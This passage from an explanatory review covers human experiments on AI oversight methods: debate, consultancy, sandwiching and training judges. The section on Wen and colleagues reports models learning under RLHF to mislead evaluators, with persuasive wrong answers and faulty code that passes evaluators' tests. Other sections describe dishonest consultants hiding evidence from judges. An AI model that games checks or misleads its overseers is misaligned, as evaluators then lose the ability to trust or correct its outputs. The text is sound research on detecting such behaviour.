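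The timing of each group's work also matters. Michael and colleagues collected debates from February to August 2023 but began the consultancies only in June, and the mix of participants changed in the meantime. Differences between the participants could therefore explain part of the difference between debate and consultancy. To check this, they used a statistical model that accounts for each judge's skill. The difference between debate and consultancy was still statistically significant, but only just (p = 0.0487, against the usual threshold of 0.05).

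Khan and colleagues avoided much of this problem by having every judge work under every condition. They also varied the pairing of questions and conditions across judges, so that neither strong judges nor easy questions could be concentrated in one group.

### Scoring how sure the judge is

A judge who is 55% sure may give the same answer as one who is 99% sure, but only the second is telling the experimenter to rely on it. Michael and colleagues asked judges for a probability before the debate began and again after every round.

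The first of these numbers is the judge's belief before any help. In 91% of debates it was between 45% and 55%, which suggests that the fiction kept prior knowledge out. Yet the floor of 60% suggests that judges who said fifty-fifty may have had a weak hunch. The experimenter can also use the first number to calculate how much a judge learned, as log2(final probability ÷ initial probability), where both are the probabilities the judge gave to the correct answer. Going from 50% to 80% is a gain of 0.68 bits, while falling to 20% is a loss of 1.32 bits.

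For the final judgment, Michael and colleagues used the rule

score = log2(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue.

Judges get the best average score under this rule if they report what they believe. For a judge who is 80% sure, reporting 80% gives an expected score of −0.72 before deductions. Reporting 95% gives −0.92, because a mistake then loses the judge 4.3 points, and reporting 99% gives −1.34.

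The table compares the 0.05 deduction for one more round with the benefit of becoming more confident. The middle column gives the gain for a judge who turns out to be right. The last column gives the gain in expected score for a judge whose probabilities are accurate, which accounts for the chance of being wrong.

| Change in confidence | Gain if the judge is right | Gain in expected score |
|---|---|---|
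| 70% to 80% | 0.193 | 0.159 |
| 90% to 92% | 0.032 | 0.067 |
| 95% to 97% | 0.030 | 0.092 |

Moving from 70% to 80% confidence gains more than the 0.05 penalty for a round, both in the score of a judge who is right and in expected score. Moving from 95% to 97% gains more than the penalty only in expected score, which also reflects the lower risk of a mistake that would greatly reduce the score. Michael and colleagues chose 0.05 based on expected score, using the step from 90% to 92% as their example.

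A judge deciding whether to continue must also consider that the next round may reduce their confidence. Suppose a judge is at 70% and thinks the round will probably raise that to 80% (two chances in three) but may lower it to 50%. The average gain is 0.067, so continuing is just worthwhile. A judge at 95% who expects to rise to 97% (five chances in six) or fall to 85% gains only 0.023 on average and should stop.

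Real judges stopped sooner than the rule recommends. In a quarter of the human debates with a wrong verdict, the judge had decided after a single round. Judges earned an hourly wage whatever they scored, and their scores counted only towards a leaderboard. Michael and colleagues suspect that the effort of another round itself discouraged judges from continuing. They suggest making judges wait at least one more round.

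The score can also show a problem that accuracy misses. Judges of human consultancies were right 74% of the time but averaged −1.24, which is worse than the −1 they would have got by saying fifty-fifty at the start and leaving. Deductions for about four rounds explain at most 0.2 of the loss, and most of it came from confident mistakes.

Such a rule works only if judges understand it. In training, Khan and colleagues used a quadratic score, which also favours honest reporting, but many judges concluded they should always claim maximum confidence. The researchers removed the score, asked for honest probabilities, and had everyone spend one or two hours on an online calibration game. Michael and colleagues instead showed judges the score they would receive if each answer were correct.

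Judges are well calibrated if they are right about 80% of the time when they say they are 80% confident, and similarly at other levels of confidence. A common measure, expected calibration error, sorts judgments into bands of confidence, finds the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages these differences, giving more weight to bands with more judgments. This measure needs a lot of data. If 150 judgments fall evenly into five bands, each band has only 30, and chance alone can easily shift its accuracy by six or seven points, so even perfectly calibrated judges would appear to have some error.

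AISI asks whether developers could train better models by giving less weight to poorly calibrated raters, or to individual ratings that the rater was unsure about.

### Letting judges abstain

A simpler way to record doubt is to let judges decline to answer. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, gave judges a slider with abstention in the middle and three levels of confidence on each side. The bonuses made abstaining the best choice for any judge who was not sure enough.

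At first, abstaining earned 15 cents. An answer at the lowest confidence level earned 30 cents if it was right and lost 5 cents if it was wrong. If p is the probability of being right, answering paid better on average when 30p − 5(1 − p) > 15, which means p above about 57%. The researchers described this threshold as roughly 60%. They later changed the bonuses to raise it to about 75%, to imitate decisions in which a mistake does more harm.

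Judges abstained less often than the financial incentives alone would suggest. In a survey, several said they disliked appearing indecisive or thought they were supposed to pick the answer that sounded better. In response, Parrish and colleagues told them that knowing when to abstain was a key part of the task and that nobody would lose the job for abstaining often.

Abstentions also complicate the comparison between groups. If the experimenter leaves them out, a group can raise its accuracy by answering only easy questions, but counting them as errors makes a cautious group look incompetent. The safest approach is to report both how often each group answered and how often its answers were right. An experimenter who collects probabilities can calculate both rates afterwards by discarding judgments below a chosen confidence level, then counting and scoring the rest.

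### Finding and training judges

An experiment's result depends on who the judges are. Michael and colleagues had 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from a university debate team and six belonged to the research team. The two best judges decided 36 human debates between them and were right in all of them, and everyone in the better half was right at least 90% of the time. With so few judges, replacing two or three could noticeably change the average accuracy. Researchers who judge their own experiment also know what it is meant to show.

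Parrish and colleagues hired 32 judges from 144 applicants and kept the 16 who were most accurate in a pilot. This is a reasonable way to find good judges, but it requires knowing the right answers, so developers can't use it to select people to oversee a system on questions that nobody can check.

Khan and colleagues tried to select judges without using the answers to hard questions. They hired 30 people, trained them for a week, and gave them another 24 questions. They then removed those who agreed least with the other judges and those who wrote poor explanations, which left 21. They later checked the answers and found that ranking people by agreement gave much the same order as ranking them by accuracy. This might not hold if most judges shared a mistaken belief, because the few who knew better would then be removed first.

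Researchers must also choose how much feedback to give judges. Michael and colleagues revealed the correct answer after every debate and met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong, to learn what practised judges could achieve. Khan and colleagues gave feedback only during training, on easy questions about magazine articles, and never told judges the answers to hard ones. This is closer to real oversight, where developers may have reliable answers only for easy cases, and it limits how much judges improve during the test. If judges do improve, the comparison groups should run at the same time so that the later one doesn't benefit from practice.

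However the experimenter selects judges, the same kind of people should provide the floor, the ceiling and the assisted judgments. If carefully selected judges get help and ordinary people don't, some of the apparent benefit of the help will come from the selection.

### How many judgments are enough

Suppose an experimenter wants to tell an accuracy of 84% from one of 74%, the figures for human debate and human consultancy in the study by Michael and colleagues. The usual aim is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if it doesn't. For two groups of equal size, the number of judgments needed in each is approximately

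7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

The 7.84 comes from the chosen power and risk of false alarm. Telling 0.84 from 0.74 takes 7.84 × 0.3268 ÷ 0.01, or about 256 per group. Smaller differences require much larger groups, and telling 0.84 from 0.79 takes about 940 per group.

Michael and colleagues compared 154 human debates with 96 human consultancies. Groups of this size would detect a true difference of ten points a little less than half the time. They found a significant difference (p = 0.04), but in groups this small only a difference of about ten points or more is significant, so the true difference could well be smaller than the one they observed.

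The formula assumes that judgments are independent, so that one judgment gives no hint about whether another is right. Repeated judgments by the same person break this assumption, because some people are better judges than others. If each judge works in only one group, the experimenter should multiply the required number by

1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the number of judgments per person and r is the correlation between judgments by the same person. With ten judgments each and a correlation of only 0.05, the multiplier is 1.45 and the requirement rises from 256 to about 371. If all judges work in both groups, most of the effect of their skill cancels out of the comparison, which is a good reason to design the experiment that way.

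The main test by Khan and colleagues produced 953 judgments, but these came from 21 people and 47 questions, or about 20 judgments per question. More judgments on the same 47 questions would provide little evidence about how debate works on other questions. Reusing stories causes the same problem if some are much easier to judge than others. Michael and colleagues found no clear sign of this, but they had fewer than three human debates per story on average, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

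Two groups of 256 fully independent judgments would need 512 stories and 512 judges, but QuALITY has only 285 Gutenberg texts before any filtering. An experiment of this size would therefore have to repeat stories, and its design and analysis need to account for that. AISI has called for small trial experiments to improve the design of such studies. A trial could give a rough first estimate of the correlations before the experimenter decides how many people to hire.

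## Tests with a time limit on reading

Several research teams have given judges the whole source but far too little time to read it. The judges can check any quote in context and search wherever they like, so help is useful only if they do better with it than they would by searching on their own for the same few minutes.

### Ninety seconds with a story

Parrish and colleagues hired 194 judges through the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk for their 90-second QuALITY experiment. In one condition, judges had only the question, two possible answers and the story. In the second, they also had extracts that writers had picked to support each answer, and in the third, they had the writers' arguments as well. Judges rotated through the three conditions and never saw the same question twice. Three people judged each question.

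Fourteen experienced writers, who had time to read the stories, wrote the arguments. They earned 50 cents each time a pilot judge chose a wrong answer they had defended and 10 cents for a right one, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

The wrong answer in each pair had tempted readers when Pang and colleagues built QuALITY. The table gives the percentage of correct judgments, split by which readers the wrong answer had tempted.

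| Readers tempted by the wrong answer | Story only | Story and extracts | Story, extracts and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both timed and untimed readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Timed readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Untimed readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Extracts raised accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points in every row. Adding the arguments lowered it by 2 to 5 points in every row, though Parrish and colleagues conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect.

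The extracts helped even though writers had chosen about half of them to support a wrong answer. All the extracts were genuine passages that judges could open in context, which saved a lot of searching. In a follow-up survey of 91 judges, those who said they read the extracts were more accurate than those who didn't, while reading the arguments made no significant difference. Twenty-one judges said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading.

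Judges also favoured longer arguments. Ten extra words in an argument made them about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported, although arguments for wrong answers were about as long as arguments for right ones.

The writers worked separately, so nobody pointed out the flaws in the opposing argument. Parrish and colleagues thought this might explain why the arguments failed. Lack of time was another possible reason.

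### Why an extra minute made little difference

Parrish and colleagues had already tried different time limits in pilot rounds with a smaller group of judges. They began with 60 seconds. Several judges said they couldn't read the arguments in that time, so the researchers allowed 90 seconds for half the questions in the next round and 120 seconds for half in the last. Accuracy barely changed, and if anything was slightly lower with 120 seconds than with 90. Longer limits helped most when judges had only the story. If the arguments had been useful but too long to read in time, longer limits should have helped most when judges had them.

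A judge can read about 5% of the story in 60 seconds and 10% in 120. With either limit, the judge can only search for a promising passage, and the extra minute may turn up nothing new. The extracts, which showed judges where to look, raised accuracy more than the extra minute did. This suggests that the hard part was finding the relevant passage.

Reading the whole story takes about 19 minutes, so the pilot provides little evidence about limits of 10 or 15 minutes, when judges could read much of it. Accuracy must rise somewhere in that range, because careful readers without a time limit get roughly nine in ten of these questions right. Before using a time limit, an experimenter could run a small trial that randomly assigns people to several limits, say 2, 5, 10 and 20 minutes, to see whether the chosen limit falls where extra time affects accuracy.

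### Five minutes and a rebuttal

In October 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested whether rebuttals would make the arguments from the 90-second experiment useful. They hired writers to produce the rebuttals. In a sample the researchers checked, 90% of the rebuttals defending a right answer and 85% of those defending a wrong one clearly responded to the opposing argument.

The 16 judges had five minutes for each judgment. Parrish and colleagues chose this limit by adding up how long the slower judges in a pilot had spent on the arguments and on the story. Judges decided once after the opening arguments and again after the rebuttals. In the comparison condition they had the story and the extracts but no arguments or rebuttals.

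Judges could also abstain, which raised their expected bonus when their confidence was below about 60% under the first bonus scheme and 75% under the second. The last column of the table excludes abstentions.

| Help | Abstain below | Judgment | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Correct when judges answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts | 60% | First | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 81% |
| Extracts | 60% | Second | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
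| Extracts | 75% | First | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 82% |
| Extracts | 75% | Second | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| Extracts and arguments | 60% | First | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% | 78% |
| Extracts and arguments | 60% | Second | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| Extracts and arguments | 75% | First | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 82% |
| Extracts and arguments | 75% | Second | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

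When the bonuses only weakly encouraged abstaining, judges who read arguments made about three more mistakes per hundred questions, and they were more often confident when wrong. This difference disappeared with the stronger incentive. Neither the arguments nor the rebuttals had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Under the stronger incentive, judges gave more correct answers the second time. The increase was almost as large for those who saw no rebuttals, so a second look at the material probably explains most of it.

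The stronger incentive also came in a later round, when the judges had more practice, so the comparison between the two incentives is less reliable than the comparison between the two kinds of help.

Poor writing doesn't seem to explain the failure, since the researchers rated a sample of the arguments and rebuttals above 7 out of 10 on average for both sides. They did notice two kinds of question. Some had a plainly false answer, so the writer defending the correct one could point to facts in the text. Others asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and a writer could make a reasonable case for either answer. Parrish and colleagues suspect that interpretive questions make debate about fiction especially difficult.

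These judges were right about 81% of the time without arguments, and careful readers are right roughly 90% of the time, so there was little room for improvement. With only 16 judges, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of a few points. The result is still evidence against a large benefit from written arguments when judges can look things up themselves.

### Five minutes with an AI assistant

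In their simplified test of sandwiching, Bowman and colleagues replaced the written arguments with a conversation. Participants chatted with a 52-billion-parameter language model that often made mistakes. For the QuALITY questions, the model received the whole story. The exam questions came from MMLU, which ranges from high school to professional level, and had no time limit. All questions had four options.

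Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each task's results, so the human figures below come from four people per task.

| Who answered | QuALITY in five minutes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 48.6% | 57.2% |
| Assistant alone, answering directly | 59.2% | 57.2% |
| Assistant alone, with the best prompting method | 66.9% | 65.6% |
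| People with the assistant | 76.8% | 75.4% |
| People with the assistant, votes combined | 86.0% | 78.0% |
| Experts, from earlier estimates | 93.5% | 90.0% |

The assistant helped individuals close 0.63 of the gap between unaided scores and estimated expert scores on QuALITY, and 0.55 on MMLU. Accepting the assistant's best answer every time would have closed 0.41 and 0.26 of the gap, so talking with the assistant helped more than deferring to it would have.

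On QuALITY, many participants said they used the assistant as a search tool. They asked it for a quote that contained the answer, or searched the story for a distinctive term from its reply, such as "radium gun". The extracts in the 90-second experiment gave the same kind of help. Using the assistant this way worked less well for questions of interpretation, where it tended to invent things. On MMLU, participants said they learned to trust the assistant on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some restarted the conversation and asked about each option separately, to see whether the answers were consistent.

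They also became too confident. The combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 89 of the QuALITY questions, but was right on only 88% of those. On MMLU it reached 99% confidence on 84 questions and was right on 81% of them. An overseer who approved actions based on such judgments would have let through about one mistake in every eight of these cases on QuALITY and one in five on MMLU.

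The excluded participants show that a time limit restricts some people much more than others. On QuALITY, one person scored 89% without help, while the other four averaged 49%. Bowman and colleagues could not entirely rule out cheating, but they thought this person was an unusually fast reader. Excluding such people fits the sandwiching design, but it removed the people the assistant was least likely to help, which probably makes the average gain look larger.

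Five minutes of reading seems to have helped most people little more than 90 seconds did. If participants either found the answer or guessed evenly among four options, a score of 48.6% means that they found it for about 31% of the questions. For the 90-second judges who had only the story and scored 68% with two options, the same calculation gives 36%. The comparison is loose because the people and questions differed, and people don't guess evenly when one option is tempting.

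### Catching errors or just deferring

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations from Bowman and colleagues' experiment and found a pattern that raises doubts about how much of the gain on MMLU came from people catching the assistant's mistakes. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the right answer and 5.6 when they got a wrong one. They did best when they sent no messages. The same pattern appeared in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model.

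Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answers to the rest. This combines the participants' knowledge with the assistant's answers without anyone having to notice an error.

A rough calculation shows how far such a strategy could go. The unaided score of 57.2% on MMLU is what participants would get if they knew 43% of the answers and guessed the others. If they accepted the assistant's answer whenever they didn't know, and it was right 57.2% of the time on those questions too, their accuracy would be

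0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 0.76.

The actual figure was 75.4%. So deference could explain the entire gain on MMLU, although the assistant was probably less accurate on the questions that participants found hard. The message counts don't prove that people worked this way, because they may have talked longer about harder questions.

On QuALITY, the number of messages was nearly the same for right and wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues argue that the strategy would not have helped there, because participants could not read the whole story in five minutes. But they could still find some answers by searching and defer on the rest. In that case, the calculation above gives 72% with the assistant's direct answers and 77% with its best prompting method, while the actual figure was 76.8%. The totals alone don't show how much checking quotes contributed.

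Deference becomes useless as oversight when the model has nearly all the information the person has. Suppose a reviewer is right 90% of the time when they feel sure, and the model is right 95% of the time on the same questions. If the reviewer overrules the model, they are more likely to make the result worse than better.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own on topics that few participants knew anything about: contract law, evidence law, surgery and the artificial language Lojban. Every question had two options, and the researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answers were right exactly 75% of the time.

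In the preliminary experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5. A longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), reports that participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it. They would have done slightly better by accepting all the model's answers. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, which was not a significant improvement. An unplanned analysis suggested that the arguments did help when the model's answer was wrong. This result deserves a proper test because those are the cases in which an overseer is needed.

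The main experiment gave people much more time. Each of 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer, knowing it was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI. Half also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up in order to check its answer.

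Participants with the suggestions were right 73% of the time, and those without them 74%. The participants did no better than someone who accepted all of GPT-4's answers, though together they spent about 1,700 hours on research if everyone used the full 20 minutes.

The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was wrong. One participant had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and took this as support for it. Recchia and colleagues see this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits one's existing beliefs. Poor suggestions from GPT-4 may also have contributed. For the questions it got wrong, subject experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

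Another ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment. Ten people are too few to show that seeing GPT-4's answer lowered anyone's score, but it clearly did not help the larger group much.

Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to the simple methods they tested, which did not include debates with several rounds. They recommend comparing any new method with an adviser who chooses which answer to defend, as an ordinary AI assistant does. They knew of no published experiment with human judges and a leading model in which an oversight method had done better than such an adviser.

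### Training a model on approval

In all of these experiments, people's judgments did not change the model. But developers also train models on such judgments. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes errors harder to catch.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the original model so that its outputs score highly with the reward model.

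People who have no time to check an answer judge it by its appearance. They may approve it because it is fluent and consistent or contains what look like quotes. The reward model learns to give these features high scores, and training then makes them more common. If the questions are too hard for the model being trained to become more accurate, it can still raise its score by making wrong answers look better, even if nobody intends this. For example, the judges in the 90-second experiment preferred longer arguments, so a model trained on their choices would learn to write longer arguments whichever answer it was defending.

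Wen and colleagues trained two small models, each with about seven billion parameters, and asked people to judge the models' outputs from before and after training. For QuALITY, 35 evaluators had three minutes with the story to decide between two answers, one of which the model had chosen and defended. For programming, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. Evaluators did not know which version of the model they were judging.

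The main measure was the false positive rate, the percentage of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct. To keep the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues calculated it only for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, people's judgments of QuALITY arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
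| QuALITY, votes from ChatbotArena, a site where users compare models | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The abstract reports that the false positive rate rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on programming. These figures are percentage points, as the QuALITY rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The relative increase was about 60% on both tasks, while the models became hardly any more accurate.

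Assuming accuracy stayed exactly the same, the first two columns of figures imply that evaluators wrongly accepted about 14 more programming outputs per hundred and wrongly rejected practically no more than before. With the reward based on QuALITY arguments, they wrongly accepted about 11 more per hundred and wrongly rejected about 5 more.

In a pilot of the programming task, evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. To imitate them, Wen and colleagues automatically rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the dataset. After training, the model produced faulty programs that also passed tests evaluators wrote later, which it had never seen. In one case, its program passed 27% of the full set of tests but every test the evaluator tried. Before training, the model's program had passed 58% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained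 model's programs were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on testing.

Evaluators worked at least as hard on the trained model's output as on the original's. They spent slightly longer on its programs and wrote slightly more tests. On QuALITY they used their full three minutes for both versions, unlike most judges in the 90-second experiment. False positives rose far less when Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actually being correct, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the increase.

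However, the training rewards were based on judgments of QuALITY arguments from Khan and colleagues' experiment, whose judges had no time limit, and not on judgments by the hurried evaluators. Wen and colleagues also did not vary the time limit, so their results don't show how many of the extra mistakes people would have caught with ten minutes or an hour per story.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. One likely problem is visible in the original paper, whose list of training inputs for QuALITY includes the question and the answer options but not the story. Without the story, a model has no good way to work out which answer is right and little choice but to make up its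 evidence, and a reward model has no way to penalise invented quotes. This setup would be unrealistic, because developers who want a model to answer questions about a document normally give it the document.

Chandna and colleagues corrected the problems in one of the three training set-ups, ran it again and found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people. Without a successful replication, though, 24.1 and 18.3 points are poor estimates of how much ordinary training increases false positives.

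## Tests where only the advisers have read the source

In 2023 and 2024, three research teams ran experiments in which only the advisers, not the judge, could read the story. Unlike the timed experiments, all three studies reported results that favoured debate. The models they used are now badly out of date, but the studies are still the main evidence on this kind of restriction, and later researchers have mostly kept their format.

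### One question, argued in two formats

Michael and colleagues published full transcripts of several sessions, including a debate and a consultancy about the same question. The question is about "The Cool War", a spy comedy in which the Russian agent Pashkov and his American rival have surgery to look like each other. The judge had to decide why Pashkov sold small arms to two Cuban agents. The correct answer was that he wanted a scapegoat for his own plans, and the wrong answer was that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans. Michael and colleagues picked this example because the judge got it right in the debate and wrong in the consultancy, so it shows how the formats work but isn't evidence that one is better.

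A debate in their experiment went as follows:

1. The judge read the question and both answers, and gave a probability for each.
2. Two debaters with access to the whole story wrote opening statements at the same time, each defending an answer that the experimenters had assigned at random.
3. The judge gave new probabilities, which the debaters could see, and either ended the session or asked for another round, usually with questions.
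4. In each further round the first debater replied, then the second, and the judge decided again whether to stop.

Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of verified quotes. The debaters wrote their opening statements simultaneously, so the dishonest one couldn't tailor a story to the honest one's argument. A debater's score rose with the final probability the judge gave their answer, and there was no penalty for long sessions, so a losing debater had no reason to give up early.

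The judge of the Pashkov debate started at 50% for each answer. The honest debater quoted a passage about the Cubans' arrest, in which they complain that "a fat little Russian" framed them. The dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge moved to 70% for the wrong answer and asked whether the fat Russian was Pashkov. The honest debater replied with a line in which Pashkov describes himself as "short and fat", and the judge, now at 60% for the right answer, asked how the framing had worked. In the third round, the honest debater quoted the decisive sentence, in which Pashkov leaves an invoice he took from the Cubans on the seat of a stolen car. The judge ended at 99% for the right answer, noting that this evidence came later in the story than the arms sale and that the other debater had not contested it.

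In the consultancy, a single adviser defended the wrong answer over 11 rounds, with double the length limits. The judge suspected that something was missing and asked what a dishonest adviser would cite for the other answer. The consultant mentioned the arrest but played it down. The consultant had already quoted the passage in which Pashkov pockets the invoice, but never said where Pashkov left the invoice. The judge asked for the first and last 500 characters of the story, which didn't help, then chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, remarking that evidence might be hidden.

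The transcripts give each verified quote's position in the story, which is enough to estimate how much each judge saw. The judge of the debate saw about 300 of the story's 7,600 words and punctuation marks, or 4%. The judge of the consultancy saw more than 1,000, or roughly 14%, but did not see the sentence that mattered.

A verified quote can also mislead by leaving out the text that follows. In a consultancy about another story, "Muck Man", the judge had to decide what people mainly gained by becoming "changelings", whose bodies doctors adapt to other planets. The consultant argued for superhuman powers and quoted a fragment about the advantages of changeling bodies. The judge asked about that fragment after the first round and kept asking for the text around it. In the sixth round, the consultant quoted the description, just after the fragment, of a law that let convicts shorten their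 sentences by working as changelings. That law supported the other answer, which was correct. Michael and colleagues describe such successful questioning as atypical.

### Results with human debaters

Michael and colleagues ran both formats with people as advisers and again with GPT-4, which was OpenAI's best model at the time. People judged all the sessions. The amounts of text in the table are estimates, calculated by multiplying the average length of a round by the average number of rounds.

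| Advisers and format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Rounds | Text written by advisers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | about 3,600 characters | 0.11 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | about 4,000 characters | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | about 4,500 characters | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | about 3,900 characters | 0.17 |

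With human advisers, debate was both more accurate and shorter than consultancy. Michael and colleagues report that debates were 68% as long as consultancies, counted in rounds, which saved judges a good deal of waiting for replies. But debaters used more of their allowance in each round, so the judge of a debate still had about 89% as much adviser text to read.

Judges were also better calibrated in human debates. They were still overconfident when they were at least 95% sure, and were right 88% of the time in those cases.

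The researchers then read every human session that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled the causes, often more than one per session. In 46% of these debates, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence when it was needed. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 29% the dishonest debater had exploited a false intuition. In consultancies, the most common cause was that a dishonest consultant had kept key evidence from the judge (52%).

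Michael and colleagues find this encouraging for debate, because better debaters should omit less, while better consultants should hide more. But these percentages come from very few cases. They are consistent with totals of 24 debates and 25 consultancies, which would make the 46% eleven debates and the 52% thirteen consultancies. A more skilled dishonest debater might also cause errors that this group never produced.

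With GPT-4 as the adviser, the results did not differ significantly between the formats. GPT-4 was poor at finding evidence and at answering its opponent. In its debate about Pashkov, 12 of the 14 speeches used the same quote about disturbances near the United States. The judge gave up after seven rounds with 65% confidence in the right answer, calling the exchange "circular".

GPT-4 was also bad at deceiving judges. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% when it defended the right one. Judges learned to ask it to summarize the whole story or argue for the other answer, and its replies often revealed that it was defending the wrong one. Human consultants defending a wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time.

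### Making AI advisers more persuasive

Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with AI models and worked harder to make them convincing. Each debate had three rounds, and both debaters wrote at the same time in every round. Software compared each quote with the story, ignoring capitalization and punctuation, and marked it as verified or unverified. Judges were told to trust only verified quotes, but AI judges sometimes believed unverified ones.

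To produce a strong argument, the researchers had the debater model write 16 versions. A second model, which had not read the story, estimated how likely each version was to persuade a judge, and the debater used the one with the highest estimate. This method needs no answer key, so developers could also use it on questions that nobody can check.

Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate and 78% with consultancy. AI judges reached 76% with debate and 54% with consultancy. Even with the quotes and arguments, they fell well short of the 92.5% that an AI judge scored when it could read the story.

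Human judges were slightly underconfident in debates, which is safer for an overseer than overconfidence. When Khan and colleagues discarded judgments made with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and judges were right on 94% of those. Combining several people's judgments of the same question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debates to between 95% and 98%. AI judges were overconfident, so discarding their less confident judgments helped less.

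To study the effect of skill, Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four models and had them compete before an AI judge. They rated the debaters on the Elo scale used in chess, on which the expected win rate of debater 1 against debater 2 is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)),

where E₁ and E₂ are their ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Each debater received separate ratings for defending right and wrong answers. Debaters were generally more persuasive when defending the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the stronger ones. When each debater then argued against a copy of itself, the AI judge was more accurate with the more persuasive debaters.

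In consultancy, by contrast, the judge became less accurate as the researchers selected for more persuasive arguments, and consultants improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that training had already made the models good at arguing for true answers, which left more room to improve at arguing for false ones.

There is also a simple reason why consultancy is so sensitive to a trusting judge. If the judge believes a share h of honest consultants and a share d of dishonest ones, and the two are equally common, accuracy is

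(h + 1 − d) ÷ 2.

A judge who believes 95% of honest consultants and 87% of dishonest ones is right only 54% of the time. The judge of a debate can't believe both sides, so a general tendency to agree does less harm.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael report in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that the AI judge in this experiment agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. This tendency to agree probably explains part of the decline.

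### Training advisers to win

Arnesen and colleagues trained a small model, with eight billion parameters, to win debates. They first had it imitate transcripts from the two earlier studies, then had it debate itself. At each turn the model wrote two versions of a speech, and the researchers continued the debate from both to see which left the judge more confident in the answer it was defending. They then trained the model to produce the more convincing version more often, without telling it which answers were correct.

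They also trained the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, on human verdicts from the earlier studies, so that it no longer agreed too readily. On 433 hard QuALITY questions, training the debaters through self-play raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. The fully trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as they had before training.

Unlike the debaters, consultants trained in a similar way ended up quoting 70% less than at the start, though this figure varied a lot. Nearly all the quotes in their second speeches repeated those in their first. They became more convincing to the judge they had trained with, but this carried over to another AI judge much less than the debaters' improvement did. The judge they had trained with was less trusting to begin with, and its accuracy did not change as they became more persuasive.

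Arnesen and colleagues also added two comparison groups that help to separate the possible benefits of debate.

| What the AI judge received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Speeches for one assigned answer | 68% |
| Speeches for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Speeches for both answers side by side, with no replies to each other | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Seven of the nine points between consultancy and debate came from hearing both sides and comparing them. The other two may come from the replies or from the training, because the model in the first three rows had trained as a consultant. Debates with only one speech per side, in which nobody could reply, were as accurate as those with two. A test of whether an exchange between advisers is worth the extra effort should include the third row's setup as a comparison group.

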